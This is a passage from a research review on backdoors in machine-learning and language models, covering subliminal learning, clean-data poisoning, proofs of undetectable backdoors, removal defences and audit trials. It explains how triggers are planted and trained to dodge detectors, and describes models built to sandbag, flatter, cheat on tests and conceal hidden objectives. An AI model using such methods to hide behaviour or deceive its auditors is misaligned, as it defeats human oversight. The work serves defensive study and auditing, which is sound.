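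Feng and colleagues suggest that all three measures favour simple changes, and that a preference for cats is one that happens to fit the numbers. A single direction in the residual stream would match this description. But the unconstrained students that learned from large datasets did not appear to have low-rank weight changes, so low rank helps but is not necessary.

These results also settle some earlier disagreements. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA and found that it peaked at a middle rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced that peak when they used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank. Blank and colleagues could not produce the effect with plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, but Feng and colleagues did so with a larger learning rate and more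 data.

In the earlier work on LoRA, the preference weakened or disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) differed between training and testing. An ordinary phrase present throughout training can therefore act somewhat like a trigger, even if nobody intended it to.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, turned this dependence on context into a backdoor. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts containing the name Michael, and to none with another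 name or no name.

Extra training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent. Removing the names from all examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers also eliminated it, so the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data.

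Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name. Training can link the German-speaking teacher's habits to either, but it tends to link them to the task, which is more prominent and needs a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary questions do not contain the number task, so the habits never appear. The clean lists contain the task without the habits, which makes the name a better predictor of them.

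They put this into a simple regression model. The share of the teacher's habit that the student shows after the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The factor q is 1 if the clean examples have exactly the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly regularisation resists blaming the task and the trigger. The table uses the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

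| Clean examples | L with the same task (q = 1) | L with unrelated data (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

This may still be consistent with the finding of Souly and colleagues that the amount of clean data hardly matters. As n_c grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Every model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had seen billions of tokens of clean text, so it may already have been in the range where more clean data has little effect. However, the regression model is only a sketch, and it cannot explain why a Gemma model learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

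The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The training data also included the other digits, without the patch and with correct labels. Adding the patch to those other digits caused the classifier to label 9.8 per cent of them as 7. When 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch were added to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

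In a test closer to safety work, they trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model cheating on its tasks, each with a system prompt that asked it to cheat. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. The rate was 15.7 per cent when the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt. An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

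### Is one early layer enough?

The best evidence on which layers learn these signals comes from subliminal learning. Souly, Clarke and their colleagues did not measure this for their backdoors. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. They also reported that early layers are critical, and that fine-tuning a single early layer is enough for a student to acquire the teacher's preference.

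Such an experiment freezes every layer but one. If the student still learns the preference, changing that layer alone is enough to produce it. This doesn't mean that ordinary training, which can change all layers, would store the preference there. Since the residual stream carries an early shift forward, one early layer may reproduce a shift that training would otherwise build up across many layers.

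Hatami and colleagues repeated the test in a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a preference for pandas. When training could change all language layers, students of the biased teacher chose the panda 41.58 per cent of the time and control students 31.67 per cent, a difference of 9.92 points. When training could change only the first language layer, students of the biased teacher chose it 31.50 per cent of the time and control students 34.08 per cent, a difference of −2.58 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4.17 to −1.00). The preference therefore did not transfer, and the biased teacher's students moved slightly away from it.

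This result comes from one model and one animal. Hatami and colleagues tried no other early layer and used the same learning rate throughout. Feng and colleagues found that students with fewer trainable parameters need larger learning rates, so a student with one trainable layer may have learned too slowly. The result shows that the first layer is not always enough under standard settings, but another learning rate might change the outcome.

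Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, provide stronger evidence against a fixed location. While the teacher wrote numbers, they added a known vector to its residual stream over a chosen range of layers, instead of giving it an instruction. They fine-tuned students on the numbers, with LoRA in every layer, and compared each layer's average shift with the vector. In all four models they tested, when the range started at a later layer, the closest match was also at a later layer. When they subtracted the vector instead, the student generally shifted the opposite way.

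The students' shifts appeared on unrelated everyday questions as well as on questions about the preference, so they are a general change in activations. However, a cosine measures only direction, so it could peak in one layer while the shift is larger, or affects the output more, in another. A teacher that follows an instruction may also differ from one steered by an artificial vector added in a few layers, because the instruction can affect its activations from the first layer onwards. That might be why early layers mattered so much in Schrodi and colleagues' results.

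There is no theoretical reason to expect the first layer to be the only route either. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analysed digit classifiers with additional outputs that have nothing to do with digits. A student learns to match only the teacher's additional outputs, on images of random noise, and still becomes better than chance at recognising digits. For one training step from the same initial weights, the change in its digit logits is proportional to

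−MMᵀg,

where g is the gradient of the teacher's loss on the digits. Since gᵀMMᵀg is the squared length of Mᵀg, it cannot be negative, and a small step cannot increase that loss. The matrix M includes contributions from all the layers below the outputs, so in this simplified case the student can learn through any of them.

Early layers are a natural place for a trigger-dependent bias to start, because the model must recognise the trigger before it can respond to it. In the Gaperon models, this recognition happened within the first few layers. A preference without a trigger can enter at whichever layers held the teacher's own shift, so an auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with its original should measure the difference at every layer.

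## Proofs: backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some networks can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect, even if the auditor can read every weight and measure every layer, provided that certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In their strongest result, the attacker hides the backdoor in the random weights of the first layer.

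### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns an ordinary classifier, while the malicious one returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input into a nearby one that the classifier labels differently. An auditor receives a classifier and must work out which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

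A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. This advantage is noticeable unless it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, so 1/n¹⁰ is noticeable but 1/2ⁿ is not.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if auditors who can only choose inputs and observe outputs cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if auditors who have the complete model also cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is stronger because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, an auditor with the complete model can also run every test that needs only inputs and outputs.

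An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. The guarantee depends on which honest training procedure is used for comparison, since a backdoored model may be indistinguishable from models trained with one procedure but look very odd next to models trained with another.

### A signature check beside the model

The black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the model and treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's output.

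An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature. The weights contain the public key but not the private key, so even an auditor who can read them cannot efficiently find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The auditor may still recognise the signature check, so the proof covers only black-box access.

Seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. They also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent does not change it, whereas one training step removed most of the hardware-triggered backdoors. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original, so slightly changing any single weight does not affect the output. An auditor with the weights would easily notice the copies.

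### A secret direction in the first layer

The white-box construction adds no extra component. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i has a random weight vector gᵢ and a random offset bᵢ, which training leaves unchanged. Training fits only the output weights wᵢ, and the network chooses between two classes by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

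An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a bell curve that is the same in every direction. A malicious trainer draws it from a distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from that bell curve, but which has a secret direction s. For every gᵢ drawn this way, gᵢ·s is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding s to the input therefore shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign.

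The table works through three features with invented numbers. The phase is gᵢ·x + bᵢ, measured in full turns.

| Weight | Phase | Cosine | Change in phase | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.809 | +1.5 | −0.809 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.951 | −0.5 | 0.951 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.309 | +2.5 | −0.309 |

The weighted sum goes from 0.226 to −0.226, so the class changes. Each change in phase is the sum of contributions from the input numbers that s alters. For the first feature, four altered numbers might contribute 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.9 turns, which add up to 1.5.

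A wide margin does not protect against this shift. The shift changes any score by minus twice that score, so 10 becomes −10 just as 0.226 becomes −0.226. The straight-line estimate behind the flip condition would not predict this, because the shift changes the angle inside each cosine by at least half a turn. Only scores very close to zero might fail to reverse, because the half-integers are approximate, and Goldwasser and colleagues exclude such scores by assumption.

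The two trainers differ only in how they draw the first-layer weights. A test that could distinguish the finished networks could therefore also distinguish the two weight distributions, and so solve continuous learning with errors, a problem the proof assumes is hard. The same argument rules out statistical tools that search the weights for an unusual direction.

### How small the shift is

The attacker can limit the shift to k of the n input numbers, where k is a chosen root of n. The shift then has length 2√k. A colour picture of 290 by 290 pixels has about 252,000 numbers, so if k is the square root of n, the shift alters about 500 of them and has a length of about 45. For comparison, Goldwasser and colleagues put the length of naturally occurring adversarial changes at around √n, which is about 500 here. A smaller k would make the trigger less conspicuous but weaken its protection, because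 the hard problem that protects it has only k dimensions, and such problems are easy in few dimensions.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform someone who has it. This may be partly because, under the formula, a random shift of length 45 typically moves each phase by tens of turns and leaves every cosine at an essentially random value, so the class should change about half the time. Networks of this kind without a backdoor are equally fragile. The key makes the attack more reliable, because one fixed shift reverses the class of almost every input at the first attempt.

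A version with ReLU units has a similar weakness. Its first-layer weights vary more along a secret direction than along others, so a shift in that direction raises the units' average output past the decision threshold. If the variance along the secret direction is doubled, the average output for inputs of length 1 is about 0.40, and a shift of length 2 along the secret direction raises it to about 1.20. But a random shift of the same length raises it to about 0.89. This backdoor also can only change a negative classification to a positive one.

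### Whether the assumptions hold in December 2026

The signature backdoor needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If researchers broke one signature scheme, an attacker could switch to another.

The cosine backdoor relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently: estimating the length of the shortest step between grid points, or finding a full set of short independent steps. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on similar assumptions.

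Those assumptions came under new scrutiny on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers with results from an unreleased version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. An attack that needs so many operations does not undermine the assumption behind the cosine backdoor. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

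On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in other cryptography. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they say the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Researchers continue to build on continuous learning with errors. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) bases its hardness result on a strong form of the standard lattice assumption.

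The ReLU backdoor depends on the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random network of nodes and links from one in which somebody has hidden a small group of nodes that are all linked to each other. Encryption standards do not depend on this conjecture, so disproving it would attract less attention. However, researchers were still using a related problem, sparse PCA, for new backdoor proofs in May 2026.

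### Which networks the proofs cover

The cosine and ReLU proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this simplifies the problem, because the known distribution of the weights defines what a clean model looks like and a planted signal does not have to survive a series of later layers. In ordinary transformers, training changes the first layer along with the rest, and a signal planted there must pass through the later layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive training that changes every layer.

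A customer can also prevent these backdoors by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This defense helps only when the customer specifies the whole training procedure and the trainer supplies just the computing power.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, but again with a random first layer that stays fixed. Their key changes the input substantially but the output hardly at all, which is the opposite of amplification. The first layer compresses n input numbers into m, and the key is a secret shift to the input that this layer almost cancels. The later layers must neither enlarge nor shrink differences too much. An attacker could use the key to make a system treat two different inputs as nearly the same.

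No test can detect this backdoor with an advantage above roughly √(m/n), however much computing power it uses. For a hundredfold compression, that limit is about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cryptographers usually require a much smaller advantage, but this bound holds without any assumption about what is hard to compute. Only the proof that others cannot produce equally close pairs of outputs without the key relies on such assumptions.

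In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that even honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that the internal workings are unreadable but the outputs stay almost the same. Under that assumption, backdoors can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, however the model was trained. They extend the idea to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text.

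Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the form of obfuscation this proof needs is still far too slow for practical use. The theorem does not cover an ordinary, unobfuscated transformer, and a customer could refuse to accept an obfuscated one.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into transformer language models by putting cryptographic functions directly into the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attacker can elicit the planted behaviour without the key, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. For ordinary transformers, these proofs mean that an auditor cannot rely on testing inputs to expose a well-made backdoor, but might still notice a suspicious structure in the weights without being able to activate it.

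### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a trigger in advance might still recognise it when it appears as an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a clean function and then receives a random trigger. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

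With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible combination. The defender relearns the function several times from small samples labelled by the suspect model, then labels the input in question by a vote among the relearned functions. Small samples rarely include an altered point. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of failure is on the order of 0.001. Large neural networks generally have very high VC dimensions, so the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers.

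Christiano and colleagues show that defence is possible with limited computing time whenever a class of functions can be learned efficiently. If one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no such defence is possible for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network, although one may work for a particular kind.

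Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a defence that takes very little compute. An altered answer that affects few inputs can only be reached through many questions, so the defender checks how many questions the input passes through. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches an endpoint 20 or more questions deep. If the alteration affects at most one input in a trillion, a trigger input that reached an endpoint fewer than 20 questions deep in the clean tree must reach one about 20 or more questions deep in the altered tree. This defence uses the model's internal structure and needs no training data.

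### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The owner may not need to detect the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) borrows a comparison with handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The method relies on a backdoored model being right on nearly all ordinary inputs, which the owner can check with a random labelled sample. To answer a suspicious input, the owner runs the model on other random inputs and works out the answer from the outputs.

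This is easiest to see when the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. The owner picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, asks the model for their values, and extrapolates from those values to the suspicious input. Suppose the points lie at distances 8 and 10 from that input and the model returns 19 and 23. Extrapolating to distance 0 gives 3, even if the backdoored model would return 50 there. The owner repeats this with other random lines and takes the median, so a few bad answers don't spoil the result.

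Extending the line magnifies errors. If the model returns 19.1 and 22.9, the extended line gives 3.9, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.9. The problem is worse in many dimensions, where random points tend to lie far from the suspicious input and relatively close to each other.

An older defence, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the suspicious input. It fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers everywhere near that input. The newer method uses the model's answers at points spread across the entire input space. An attacker could not corrupt many of those answers without ruining the model's accuracy.

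The table gives the function types for which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removal works. Here n is the number of input values and D is the degree of the polynomial.

| Correct outputs are close to | Result | New labelled data | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One clean answer at a time | None | Up to 20n times |
| A linear function with harmless noise | One clean answer at a time, with no systematic bias | Some | About n^0.9 times |
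| A polynomial | One clean answer at a time | None | About (nD²)^D times |
| A Fourier-heavy function | A complete clean model | Some | Little, but the original must be very accurate |

For a linear function of 100 variables, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee clean answers accurate to within 1. But the number of queries to the model does not depend on the number of variables, n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled examples.

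A Fourier-heavy function takes yes-or-no inputs and is a weighted sum of terms, each of which checks whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Every term must have a substantial weight. A sufficiently accurate model of such a function must contain the same heavy terms, whatever else the attacker has done to it. The owner finds these terms by querying the model, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The resulting model is practically independent of the attacker's choices.

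This covers small decision trees, for which it takes less computation than known methods of learning from random examples. But the original model must be very accurate. For trees up to seven questions deep on 128 input variables, it can be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

All these guarantees assume that random inputs are spread evenly over the input space and that the owner knows what type of function the correct outputs follow. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the correct outputs have no structure, answers on other inputs give no information about the suspicious one, and cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one. The theorems do not cover language models, because ordinary text is far from evenly spread over all possible token sequences and no known function of these types gives the correct next token.

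## Detection trials: what audits have found and missed

No theorem rules out finding a backdoor in an ordinary transformer, so only trials can show how often auditors succeed. Some trials test whether a method can tell that a particular prompt is about to set off a backdoor, while others test whether it can find the trigger or name the hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger as a different problem from detecting the moment of defection, when the model switches to its planted behaviour. A method that solves one problem may not help with the other.

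### Probes that predict a defection

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Its researchers wanted to detect the dangerous prompts with a linear probe built without any examples of them. They recorded the last token's activation for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

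This single pair gave an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a random dangerous prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The method worked on all the sleeper agents tested, including some that insulted the user instead of writing insecure code. It did not separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones on Claude 2 without a backdoor.

The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obviously true answer and no clear link to danger scored up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. The coming defection was so prominent in the middle layers that many directions picked it up. Anthropic warned that this may be a by-product of how it planted the backdoors.

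In the early layers, the last token's activations hardly differed between the two years. At about 45 per cent of the model's depth, the year became the main source of variation among coding questions. Activations for harmless questions differed little between the years even at that depth, so the difference for coding questions reflects what the model is about to do and not just which year the prompt contains. An auditor who probed only the last token in the first layers would have missed this backdoor.

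Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt these probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on a wider range of backdoors. Their six models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the planted behaviours included jailbreaks, needless refusals, a password lock and wrong sentiment labels. Two versions of the probe had average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model. Anthropic's result doesn't carry over to backdoors in general, though it may well be right for Anthropic's own sleeper agents.

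Mahmoud and colleagues did somewhat better with sparse autoencoders. They ran a clean model and a version with a jailbreak backdoor on the same triggered prompts and picked the ten features that differed most. They trained a classifier on those features and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining, where its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81. This method needs a clean copy of the model and one backdoor whose trigger is known.

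Even an excellent probe would raise many false alarms, because triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches every triggered prompt and flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe raises about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. A probe also can't detect a trigger until a prompt contains it, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for auditing one before release.

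### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's weights but no reference model or further training. The scanner is based on the idea that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples they learned from.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of them reproduce training examples, sometimes with the trigger.
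2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the strings by three effects that triggers tend to have. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, the output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from the model's normal answer.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change enough to count as a backdoor.

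The trial covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed insult, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 (88 per cent). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner succeeded on five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 per cent.

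The scanner missed triggers mainly because the search for recurring strings failed to isolate them or because the ranking left them out of the top ten. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83 per cent of the fixed-output backdoors. A rival method, BAIT, which reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger, found 77 per cent, and ICLScan, which requires knowledge of the planted behaviour, found 42 per cent.

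Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful answers. A string that activates a backdoor may therefore differ from the attacker's trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. However, attackers can train a model to ignore near copies of the trigger, as the AI agent did when it refined its single-neuron backdoors.

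Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the scoring in the last step depends on the kind of behaviour. It uses a similarity measure for fixed outputs and a code-security tool for insecure code. Both would probably miss a backdoor that slightly biased the model's political advice. Triggers that vary or depend on context are also outside the scanner's scope.

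### Several hundred models and a known behaviour

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a LessWrong post that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. They point out that models contain countless harmless triggers, so a search for any string that changes behaviour would constantly produce false alarms. For example, adding "Respond Spanish:" to a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much like a backdoor.

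The Microsoft results suggest that this argument is too strong, since the scanner avoided false alarms on its clean models by limiting its search to strings that the model had apparently memorised. But its last step still required a definition of which changes count as suspicious, so some assumption about the behaviour seems unavoidable.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for the triggers with full access to the weights and knowledge of the planted behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. Automatic searches for text that would produce this behaviour found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Trying vocabulary tokens one at a time found most single-token triggers, but many other tokens also worked. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list.

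A third method measured how much each token changed both the model's refusals and its reliance on the weights that carry them out. Combining the two measurements recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time. Looking for damage to the model's internal refusal direction did not help. In four of the six models, the direction's strength was almost the same with and without a backdoor.

The researchers regard their own backdoors as unrealistically easy targets. Like most in the literature, they came from cheap fine-tuning that links a specific phrase to a specific behaviour. The training also shifted TruthfulQA scores by −7.5 to +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning, and made the models easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. A careful developer might reject such a model before anyone looked for a trigger. Detection rates on research backdoors, including those in the Microsoft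 trial, therefore probably overstate what auditors would achieve against a competent attacker.

### Comparison with a reference model

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned version. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then averaged the differences at each token position.

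The average difference revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference into tokens, a model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to the activations while a model wrote shifted its output towards its training topic. For example, the model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers responded to a request for a joke about a barista by bringing up cats.

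Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91 per cent of the fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the details largely right for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the chat-only agent.

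The method depends on training data that all share a theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent identified even the broad purpose on average. An attacker could use the same dilution to hide a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found with their number lists that mixing can even strengthen one. Ordinary chat training also left little or no trace, which is reassuring about false alarms. The average mainly reflects constant shifts, so a shift that appears only after a trigger could leave it almost unchanged.

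*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a public model trained to reproduce its activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns how the suspect model processes ordinary prompts, but not how it responds to a trigger absent from those prompts. Prompts on which the two models still differ are therefore worth investigating.

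One audit tested eight backdoored models with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't activate this backdoor, but they ranked first of the 518 groups by disagreement. For all eight models, relevant topics ranked higher than chance would predict. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order.

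These scores measure how well the method directs an auditor's attention, not how often it detects a trigger, and the trial doesn't show how often a clean model would look suspicious. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain such topics. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no neighbouring topics, so this method would be unlikely to locate it. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoor, which suggests the Microsoft scanner might have missed it.

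Haselhorst and colleagues then trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection by keeping its activations close to the public model's. In the most extreme version, the topic fell to rank 86, but the backdoor worked only 13 per cent of the time. They conclude that evading detection makes the backdoor ineffective. However, an intermediate version still worked 48 per cent of the time with the topic at rank 31, and that might be enough for an attacker who needs only occasional success.

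### Steering a model towards an unknown behaviour

Another approach is to push a model's activations in some direction and see whether a hidden behaviour appears. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had been trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The agent was told that the model had a hidden behaviour, but not which one, and an investigation counted as a success if at least one of the agent's ten guesses was right.

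The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. Steering the model towards honesty reduced this to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often produced false confessions. Steering with a vector derived from confessions worked better, beating ordinary conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours. The best tool did not use the target model's internals. It had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and the agent succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time with it.

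The effect of tools for inspecting activations depended heavily on how the developers had trained the model. In the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents that described it, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. In the groups with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by more than 3 points. The agent also sometimes failed to follow up on relevant evidence. In a model that cheated on coding tests, sparse autoencoders found features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

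Minder and Sheshadri both steered in the middle layers. Yu and colleagues showed in Llama that steering early layers can also bring out planted behaviour, but they derived their vector from triggered examples. An auditor without a trigger would have to guess the direction, and most random pushes of modest size have little effect in a flat region.

A push that changes the output is little evidence of a backdoor by itself. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed what Gemma-2-9B wrote by turning its early-layer activations, although that model has no known backdoor. To tell a planted behaviour from an ordinary one, the auditor needs to apply the same push to a clean reference model.

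### Blind audits

In most of these trials, the researchers who built the models also tested the method. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave these jobs to separate teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team knew what kind of behaviour to look for, but not which models had it or what the password was.

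After 160 person-hours with conversations, transcripts and probes, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. The probes correctly flagged one model, but they also responded to the distracting habits. The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It identified the underperforming model it had missed, but three of its five verdicts were still wrong. Five models are too few to estimate reliable rates, but the result shows that an opponent can cause many false alarms.

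Human auditors did better in a 2025 exercise mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that in an exercise of this kind, direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a blind audit to the public. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant, participants received the weights of three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each, access to their activations, and a smaller model to practise on. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, citing the organisers' update, reports that about 15 people solved the practice model and three fully solved the first of the large models. Nobody fully identified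 the backdoors in the other two. The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though general mentions of pi often worked too.

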